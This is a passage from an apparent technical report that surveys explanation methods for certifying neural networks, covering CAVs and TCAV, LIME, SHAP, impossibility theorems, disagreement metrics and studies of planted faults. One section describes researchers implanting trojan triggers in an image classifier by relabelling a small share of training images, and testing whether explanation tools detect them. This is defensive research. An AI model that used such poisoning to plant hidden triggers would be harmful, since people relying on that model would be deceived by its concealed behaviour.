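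### When the classifier's direction is not the concept's

A CAV can be misleading even when the examples are good, because a classifier finds the direction that best separates two sets of activations, which need not be the direction in which the concept changes them. Suppose the concept raises unit A by 1 and has no effect on unit B, and both units also rise and fall with the brightness of the photograph. A classifier can cancel out the brightness by subtracting B from A. If the correlation between the units is 0.9, the best separating direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). If the class score depends only on unit B, and rises with it, this CAV gives a negative sensitivity, although adding the concept to a photograph wouldn't change the score.

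Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose pattern-based CAVs to avoid this. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern-based CAV is simply the difference between two averages:

v ∝ (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

In the example this gives (1, 0), the true direction.

To measure how far real CAVs diverge from a concept's true direction, the researchers made pairs of images that differed only in the concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. The pairs showed skin lesions with and without a timestamp, hand X-rays with altered brightness, and artificial birds with one changed part. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAVs lay closer to the true direction than the usual ones. The usual classifiers separated the images better,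 as expected, since they are trained to do that.

The error can affect TCAV scores. In a test with artificial birds, each class had one defining part, such as its wings or beak, and the other parts varied at random, so the defining part should have had an extreme score. Pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme score possible on all three networks, but the usual CAVs gave less extreme scores on two of them. For some birds whose class depended on the wings, noise in the usual CAV made the sensitivity negative.

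A more accurate direction also helps engineers repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained the VGG16 lesion classifier with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp direction. Before the repair, 62% of an attribution map's relevance lay on the timestamp. Retraining with a pattern-based CAV reduced this to 26%, and retraining with the usual CAVs reduced it to between 54% and 60%. The other two networks hardly changed with either kind of CAV. Pahde and colleagues still recommend the usual CAVs for deciding whether an image contains a concept, because that task depends on separating images with the concept from those without it.

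### Variance between runs

Each new set of random images produces a slightly different CAV. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so doubling N roughly halves the variance. Experiments on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text, were consistent with this.

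The TCAV score often doesn't stabilise in the same way. Its variance fell at first and then levelled off, however many random images were used to compute the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV reverses the sign of that sensitivity, which step 6 turns into a change from 0 to 1. They warn that an engineer may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and draw opposite conclusions about the same network.

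They therefore advise anyone with a fixed budget of random images to divide it among several runs and average the scores, whose variance then falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. Smaller sets make each CAV noisier, and the problem lies in counting signs. They replace the count with the average of

Φ(α × S(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, but a sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5. For the alarm with the readings as the layer, α = 3 changes the score for "sensor 1 high" from 0.26 to 0.63, on the correct side of 0.5.

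Under a Gaussian model, one choice of α lets a single CAV trained on all the images give the same average score as several runs, with no more variance. Another choice makes the score a probability that the concept's influence is positive. Either choice would help an assessor reproduce an applicant's score, provided the applicant states α and how it was chosen.

Researchers also use these directions to steer language models, for example by adding a vector to the activations to change the sentiment of the text. Wenkmann and Garreau's text experiments used film reviews, with concepts defined by adjectives, on a BERT sentiment classifier and on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The CAVs stabilised at about the same rate as in image networks. This is an encouraging sign of repeatability, but even a perfectly repeatable direction can represent the wrong concept.

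### Faster estimates, curved concepts and single images

The difference of averages is also fast because it needs no classifier training. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression, and find that the method gives the most stable CAVs for a given computing time. FastCAV, a recent variant, subtracts the average of all the activations from the concept's average. The resulting vector is shorter than the difference of averages but has the same direction, so the TCAV score is identical for the same images.

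A single direction can't separate every concept from its absence. If a network represented "extreme temperature" by both very high and very low values of one unit, for example, no direction would separate extreme from moderate temperatures. Concept activation regions use a kernel method to replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Their computing time grows quadratically with the number of random images, while that of ordinary CAVs grows linearly.

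TCAV describes a whole class, so it does not help an investigator explain a single failure. Shukla describes CAVLI, which combines TCAV with LIME. CAVLI divides the image into superpixels, finds those most associated with a concept such as "grassland" and those that contributed most to the decision, and measures the overlap. In a photo of a cow, a large overlap suggests that the decision depended on the grass, but the same superpixels might also contain the cow's legs.

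### ConceptSMILE, an audit of concept outputs

Some systems output concepts, for example "lesion present, confidence 0.8". ConceptSMILE, from Mollapour and colleagues, tests whether these outputs depend on the right part of the image. Like LIME, it masks superpixels and fits a surrogate, but the surrogate predicts how much each concept's response changes. For each concept, it also calculates the correlation between how heavily the masks covered the relevant region and how much the response changed. To test stability, it adds a date or a logo to the image and checks whether the explanation stays the same.

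Mollapour and colleagues used retinal photographs to compare MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with a model that answers written questions about images. MedSAM located the concepts better, but the question-answering model's responses for blood vessels followed the evidence more faithfully, and its explanations were more stable under some of the added marks. An applicant could therefore need different evidence for different concepts, even within one system.

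The experiment involved no diagnostic classifier, so it tested whether the concepts were reliable, not whether any decision depended on them. It also didn't use CAVs, but an engineer could apply the audit to a CAV by treating a(x) · v, the extent of the activations along the CAV, as the concept's response. If masking the stripes in a photograph left this number unchanged, the engineer would have good reason to doubt a CAV labelled "striped".

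### Concepts nobody named

TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody supplies, which is a serious limit for certification. For the chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", an engineer could have computed a CAV from images with and without the word, but only after suspecting that the word mattered. A report in which twenty medical concepts all score as doctors expect would not reveal this reliance.

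Discovering concepts automatically reduces the dependence on human guesses. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) cuts images of a class into segments, groups similar segments into candidate concepts and applies TCAV to each group. It might find the word "portable", which occupies one part of the image, but it would be less likely to find a cue spread across the whole image, such as the altered brightness in the hand X-rays. A person still has to look at each group and decide what it represents.

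An assessor could also calculate how much of a layer the named concepts cover. Twenty CAVs span at most 20 dimensions of a layer with 2,048 units, so TCAV does not test the class score's sensitivity in the other 2,028. The share of the gradient within the tested dimensions would give a rough coverage figure, comparable to structural coverage in software testing. A low figure would be a reason to look for more concepts, but a high one would be harder to interpret. A single concept covers the whole of the alarm's one-unit layer, so even the faulty alarm that ignores x₂ would reach 100%.

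## What each method reveals about the decision boundary

The table lists the answers from earlier sections for the two-sensor alarm at (1, 1). The true decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.8.

| Method | Answer at (1, 1) | Question it answers | What it leaves unknown about the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, on-off samples, equal weights | 0.5 for each sensor | Which linear score best fits the four on-off inputs? | Its position (the surrogate's own boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.1) |
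| Anchor | "x₁ ≥ 0.8" | Which conditions are enough for an alarm? | Where the alarm sounds when x₁ is below 0.8 |
| Gradient | 0 for each sensor | How does a tiny change in a reading affect the score? | Everything |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 for each sensor | How much of the rise in score along a straight path belongs to each sensor? | Its position, and whether one sensor is enough |
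| SHAP | 0.5 for each sensor if absence means 0, 0.083 if it means an average | How much does knowing each reading change the score, averaged over both orders? | Its position, and whether one sensor is enough |
| Corrected Shapley scores | 0.5 for each sensor | Which readings guarantee the alarm? | How far the readings can fall before it stops |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | Just past (0.4, 0.4), about 0.85 away | What is the nearest silent input? | Every other point on it |
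| TCAV at the hidden unit | 1.0 for "sensor 1 high" and for "sensor 2 high" | For what share of inputs does the score rise towards the concept? | Its position, and any difference between the sensors |

Only the anchor, the corrected scores and the counterfactual depend on the threshold of 0.8. An assessor could combine the anchors and the counterfactual to find points on the boundary. If the cut-offs in the anchors "x₁ ≥ 0.8" and "x₂ ≥ 0.8" are as low as possible, and higher readings never turn the alarm off, the boundary passes through (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). The counterfactual adds (0.4, 0.4). An assessor who already knew that the boundary was straight could draw it from any two of these points, but otherwise infinitely many curves pass through all three. What an assessor can learn from an explanation therefore depends heavily on what they already know about the model.

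### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

Several of these answers differ although each is correct. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the black box f over some set of inputs around x₀. Each method returns the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is random noise that turns x₀ into other inputs. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g fits there.

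| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | Gaussian noise added to the input | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the number very close to 1 | Slopes |
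| LIME | Random features switched off, weighted by nearness | Scores |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features switched off, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Scores |

On this view, the gradient and Integrated Gradients describe different neighbourhoods, so their results at (1, 1) don't contradict each other. Slope-matching methods determine the coefficients of g but not its constant term, so even a perfect match gives the tilt of a decision boundary but not its position.

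Han and colleagues call their main result a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve on f over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. For the alarm, d is 0.25, measured as the absolute difference in score. The flat surrogate g = 1 is exact near (1, 1) but off by 1 at (0, 0). The LIME surrogate in the table, 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, is the linear model that achieves this minimum, but it still gets 27.5% of the decisions wrong.

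The theorem does not apply to a linear black box, because d is then 0. Han and colleagues use this case to choose between methods by requiring that an explanation of a linear model return that model. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this requirement. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a feature with a large weight looks unimportant wherever its value is small. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion for binary data.

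An assessor should consider the neighbourhood before adopting that recommendation. For the alarm's continuous readings, the recommended gradient is the least useful answer in the table at (1, 1), because the inputs that matter for certification extend well beyond the flat area. The neighbourhood also affects any test of the explanations. Han and colleagues changed the unimportant features and measured how little the prediction changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. An applicant could therefore make almost any of these methods look good by testing it on the kind of change it was built to describe.

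They also point out that LIME software doesn't appear to hold back samples for checking the fit, as engineers would when training any other model, so a surrogate may fit its own samples but fit others poorly. An assessor could ask for the error on fresh samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone reporting attributions state their choice of value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule (which governs how a total is divided), where these apply.

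### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

The no free lunch theorem allows an explanation to be accurate in its own neighbourhood. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, reach a harsher conclusion, which concerns the area right around the input. They make three assumptions:

- The attribution is complete, so its numbers add up to the score's difference from the baseline.
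- The attribution is linear, so that when a model adds up separate functions of single features, an engineer can explain each function on its own.
- The model class is moderately rich. Whatever a model does near the input, the class contains others that do the same there and something different elsewhere.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. When an attribution method has these properties and the model class is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, inferring the model's behaviour from an attribution can be no better than random guessing.

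A score that depends on one sensor shows why. Suppose the reading is 0.5, and the engineer wants to know whether the score rises or falls as the reading increases. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the score equals either the reading or 1 minus the reading. Everywhere else it is constant, apart from narrow ramps that join the pieces. The SHAP values below use uniformly distributed readings as background.

| Score near 0.5 | Score elsewhere | SHAP value | Integrated Gradients from 0 |
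|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Falls | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Rises | 0.8 | −0.24 | −0.3 |
| Falls | 0.8 | −0.24 | −0.3 |

Both attributions compare the score at 0.5 with scores elsewhere, and neither uses the direction of the score near 0.5. An engineer who sees 0.24 therefore can't tell the first row from the second. If the engineer answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p in the first row and 1 − p in the second. The average over the two rows is always 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. With more features, the same construction works on each feature separately, by linearity.

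The sign of an attribution doesn't reliably show how the score behaves near the input either. That behavior is identical in the first and third rows, but the attributions have opposite signs. *VARSHAP* (2025) calls this problem global dependency and proposes a local attribution based on variance instead.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result to three tasks: describing local behaviour, finding spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. Finding spurious features is the assessor's task with the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable".

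An assessor can avoid this problem by defining the task and then querying the model. Here the task is to find out whether the score rises between 0.45 and 0.55, which takes two queries. A harder task might be to find how often the alarm stays silent within some region around an input. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows that about 18,500 random queries in that region are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This number doesn't grow with the number of features. The queries measure decisions rather than scores, so the estimate takes the threshold into account.

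This advice only helps an assessor who already has a question, but an attribution can still suggest one.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only complete and linear attributions. Günther and colleagues consider gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals within one framework that requires no particular task. They begin with a class of models that the receiver considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The score at x₀ rules out every model with a different score there, and the explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it leaves a less flexible set of models than before.

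They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, label each by a coin toss σᵢ = +1 or −1, and choose the model g in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average of the best achievable match,

Rₙ = E[max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)].

If this number is the same before and after the explanation, the explanation hasn't helped the receiver predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. The definition is stricter than faithfulness, since "The score is 1 because the score is 1" is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing.

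| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials, and linear functions with tiny wiggles | Linear functions, polynomials of limited degree, and functions whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP (interventional) | Decision trees of unlimited depth, and sums of such trees | Trees of limited depth, given a large enough n |
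| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth, given a large enough n |
| Anchor with precision 1 | None of the classes tested | Even trees of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of unlimited depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, given a large enough n |
| Counterfactual known to be the nearest | None of the classes tested | Even trees of unlimited depth and all continuous functions |

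The proof for gradients on differentiable functions takes four steps:

1. Draw the random inputs and toss the coins for their labels.
2. Among the models that agree with f at x₀, take one that fits the labels as well as possible.
3. Bend this model in a tiny region around x₀ until its gradient there equals f's. The region can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, because a differentiable function may bend as sharply as necessary.
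4. The bent model now has the right score and the right gradient at x₀, and it fits the labels exactly as well as before.

Since this works for practically every draw, the complexity doesn't fall. The gradient rules out many individual models, but for each one, another model that behaves the same almost everywhere remains possible.

This result is perhaps unsurprising for gradients, which depend only on a tiny area around x₀. SHAP uses scores from much further away, but apart from the overall average score, the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. For the alarm at (1, 1), those inputs are the top and right edges of the square of possible readings, and the decision boundary touches neither edge. A very deep tree can change its decisions almost anywhere else and keep the SHAP values the same by making changes that cancel out in the average score.

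The two explanations that survive in every class both describe a whole region. Proving that no silent input lies within 0.84 of (1, 1) settles the alarm's decision for about 55% of the square, whereas an ordinary counterfactual search that merely finds (0.39, 0.39) settles it only at that point.

An applicant can also make a gradient informative by adding a guarantee of local stability, which gives a radius within which the gradient changes only slowly. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero, which alone doesn't determine the decision at any other input. A proof that the gradient stays at zero for every input within 0.7 would show that the score is 1 throughout that region, which covers 38% of the square. Nearly all of this information comes from the guarantee, which someone has to establish separately.

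### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations give no tangible information unless there is evidence that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine that such methods are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the EU AI Act. Their argument assumes exact calculations and also applies to developers debugging their own models, so it doesn't depend on poor software or dishonest suppliers.

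The conclusion bears hardest on claims that a model has no faults, because a single counterfactual can still expose one.

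## Whether explanations find real faults

How often an explanation leads a person to a fault in a real model is an empirical question. Some researchers score explanations for faithfulness, and others plant a fault in a model and test whether anyone can find it.

### Scoring an explanation without the right answer

Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people who use post-hoc explanations typically don't have access to the true importance of each feature. Researchers therefore edit the input and watch how the model responds.

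The deletion test removes features in order of their claimed importance and records the model's score after each removal. If the explanation ranks the right features first, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the score curve counts as good. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, and a large area counts as good. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed both tests for images in 2018.

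For the two-sensor alarm at (1, 1), with removal meaning a reading of 0, the tests give these results:

| Alarm | Sensor ranked first | Scores after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ignores x₂ | x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ignores x₂ | x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the faulty alarm, both tests correctly rate the ranking with x₁ first as the better one. For the original alarm, every explanation gets a deletion area of 0.75, as bad as the wrong ranking gets for the faulty alarm, because the remaining sensor keeps the score at 1 after the first is deleted. The areas can help an engineer compare two rankings for the same model and input, but they are a poor basis for a pass mark.

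Removing features also creates inputs unlike the training data. If an engineer blacks out part of a photograph and the score falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network was using, or it may be that the training data contained no black squares. For example, the alarm with a hidden defect has a score that drops to 0 whenever x₂ is more than 0.5 below x₁. Removing x₂ from (1, 1) triggers the defect and removing x₁ doesn't, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first does better on the deletion test. If the sensors always agree in flight, that ranking depends entirely on an input that never occurs.

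Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data as well, train a new network and measure how much accuracy falls. The new network has seen blanked-out areas during training, so a drop can no longer be explained by their unfamiliarity. By this test, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

Retraining causes a different problem for an assessor, who wants to know about the original network. Suppose the sensors always agree and the alarm under assessment uses only x₁. An explanation that ranks x₁ first is correct, but once x₁ is removed, a retrained alarm can make the same decisions from x₂ without losing accuracy, so ROAR scores the explanation as worthless. Krishna and colleagues add that people often use explanations when they have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain it either.

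Some newer metrics test explanations on cases where part of the correct answer is already known. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds to a synthetic dataset a feature calculated from the model's output plus noise. An explanation that credits this feature for the output mistakes an effect for a cause. Mollapour and colleagues score concept explanations separately for attribution accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency, so a good score on one is less likely to obscure a bad score on another.

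### When methods disagree

Without a trustworthy score, engineers often run several methods and compare the results. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

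The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. For example, suppose one explanation of a loan decision ranks income (+), debt (−) and age (+) highest, and another ranks debt (−), income (−) and address (+) highest, with age fourth.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
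| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings of income, debt and age | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs among those three features that come in the same order | 0.67 |

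Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to tabular, text and image models. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Han and colleagues' framework predicts this split, because the first pair returns slopes and the second multiplies slopes by feature values. In most comparisons between methods on a news classifier, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 over superpixels, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over pixels.

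*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is uninformative because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, then measuring the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as substantive.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that one method can give different explanations when its settings change, and that several methods can agree and all be wrong. At (1, 1), for example, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give 0.5 for both the original alarm and the one that multiplies the readings, so their agreement doesn't show which alarm is being explained.

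Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or recency, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity.

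Fourteen people is a small sample, but the appeal to intuition should worry an assessor. If a network has learned a bad rule, its explanation ought to clash with intuition, so someone who prefers explanations that look sensible may discard evidence of the bad rule.

Disagreement between explanations of different models is more informative. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and 8.0% had no top-three feature in common. An applicant who replaces a model therefore can't reuse the old model's explanations, even if the new one makes the same predictions.

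### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what an explanation should find, which they don't know for real models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. For the faulty versions, they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm the fault, they added the mark to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if the mark switched its answer to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and sound if the rate was below 10% for every mark and class.

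For a tagged image, a perfect map of a faulty network would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely the faulty networks' actual maps matched that ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also gives the same score for sound networks, which didn't use the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
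| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs the two cases are almost indistinguishable, so an assessor who saw a highlighted tag could easily reject a sound network. For the blurred background, the match in faulty hand X-ray networks was only 0.13 to 0.21.

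An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal the unknown fault. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest, because their own scale classes 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did change. But an assessor normally has only one network, with no sound version to compare it with.

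TCAV identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised no false alarms on sound networks. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. ACE, which looks for concepts automatically, was little help because its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

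Another method tested, training-point ranking, estimates how much each training example affects the model's loss on a given input. For an input with the planted mark, a faulty network's top-ranked examples tended to have the mark too. This reveals the fault only if the engineer already thinks to examine a marked input. A common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top examples from the input's own class, even improved in faulty networks.

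Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 in both groups. SmoothGrad, TCAV and training-point ranking each lowered it to 3 in the uninformed group. The median fell to 2 only among informed people using TCAV. Explanations seem to have made people warier, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Training-point ranking also lowered the uninformed group's rating of a sound classifier to 3. The students in the husky and wolf study did better, but their test was easier.

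### A reply to the negative results

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted mark, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple synthetic images. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these networks to distinguish faulty networks from sound ones, and tested it on the other 60. Guessing would be right half the time.

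| Explanation | Accuracy, depending on the planted mark |
|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72% to 83% |
| Training-point rankings | 80% to 89% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% |

With heat maps, the classifier was 84% to 90% accurate on images from the affected class that didn't contain the mark. The explanations evidently carried information about the fault, often in a form that people can't see. But the classifier needed many networks with the same known fault to use that information, and an assessor has one network with a fault nobody has identified.

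Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scale. In a toy task, an ideal heat map scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. If the scale is that insensitive, it may explain some of the small gaps between faulty and sound networks in Adebayo and colleagues' results. The criticism doesn't affect their user study, which is the better evidence for certification.

### Implanted trojans

A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images, about one in 3,000 for patch and style triggers.

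| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four trojans of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| The style of the whole image | Elephant-skin texture makes any image "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| A natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a test set would give little warning.

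The researchers tested 16 attribution methods under favorable conditions, using 100 images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time, consistently beat an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Five other methods, including plain saliency maps and LIME, beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly.

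Feature synthesis tools construct an input from scratch that produces a chosen output, so they don't need an image with the trigger. These inputs are similar to the strongly activating inputs that EASA lists among its examples for convolutional networks. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools on 1,000 people, with 100 people for each tool and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. Participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

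No single tool brought average success above 50%. Visualising the output for the wrong class worked better than visualising neurons inside the network, and no tool helped much with style triggers. The group that saw all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. An assessor wouldn't have a list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that implanted faults tend to be strongly learned, so real ones may be harder to find.

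One of the tools also found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of natural images for ones that change a classifier's answer when pasted into another picture. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope could change a ResNet-18's answer to "carton", and pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle could change it to "tricycle". Like a counterfactual, each of these misclassifications is itself a failed test.

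### The horse tag and the chest X-rays

In the best-known naturally occurring case, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. It scored well because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019), which describes the case, is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

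Heat maps of horse pictures highlighted a tag in the corner. The investigators' procedure, SpRAy, grouped the heat maps of many images so that repeated patterns stood out from the oddities of single pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) credits this clustering with revealing such faults without prior knowledge of the cue. A person still had to recognise that the tag had nothing to do with horses. The investigators then confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified it as a horse. This test is stronger evidence than the heat maps or the clustering, and it requires only queries to the model.

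In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar fault in networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images largely came from different sources, so features that identified the source helped to predict the disease. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and areas outside the lungs, and images from a generative model gave further clues. To find the fault, they also needed X-rays from other hospitals, where the networks performed much worse, and had to know how others had assembled the datasets. The poor results at other hospitals would have been enough for an assessor to refuse approval, but the explanations helped to show what had gone wrong and what to fix.

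Unlike these investigators, an applicant for certification may prefer not to find a fault. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that a flattering selection of explanations can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency, and that quality metrics offer limited protection. It recommends constraints on how people generate and report explanations, set before anyone sees the results.

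### Newer searches for shortcuts

The networks in the 2022 and 2023 experiments are now old, and much recent work follows SpRAy in pooling explanations over a dataset. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with datasets where very few images lack the shortcut. They also compared methods for repairing a faulty network and found that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, was the most consistently effective. Bender also led the work that introduced this method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

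Pooling heat maps works best when the cue stays in one place, as the horse tag did. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects to assuming this, because a shortcut's position may vary from image to image, as a fork's position on a table can.

The most encouraging result is for audio classifiers. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers came to rely on four of them. The paper's method clearly identified three of the four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without shortcuts. This is a better record than the heat maps had in 2022, but four faults are too few to give a reliable success rate.

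A shortcut that appears in few training images may also be harder to find, even if its consequences are serious. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in varying shares of the training images for a small classifier. Its maps, which trace a prediction back to regions of training images, concentrated more on the patch as the patch became more common.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) increased the share of images with a planted shortcut from 0% to 100%. As a network relies more on the shortcut, it should rely less on real concepts, and a good explanation should give those concepts lower scores. On photographs of faces, however, a concept-based surrogate built with CAVs gave real concepts much higher scores at 100%, when the network's accuracy on clean images had collapsed. The correlation was −0.84, whereas a reliable method would have given a strongly positive one.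 High scores for sensible concepts can therefore come from a network that has stopped using them, even though an applicant would naturally present those scores as evidence in its favor.

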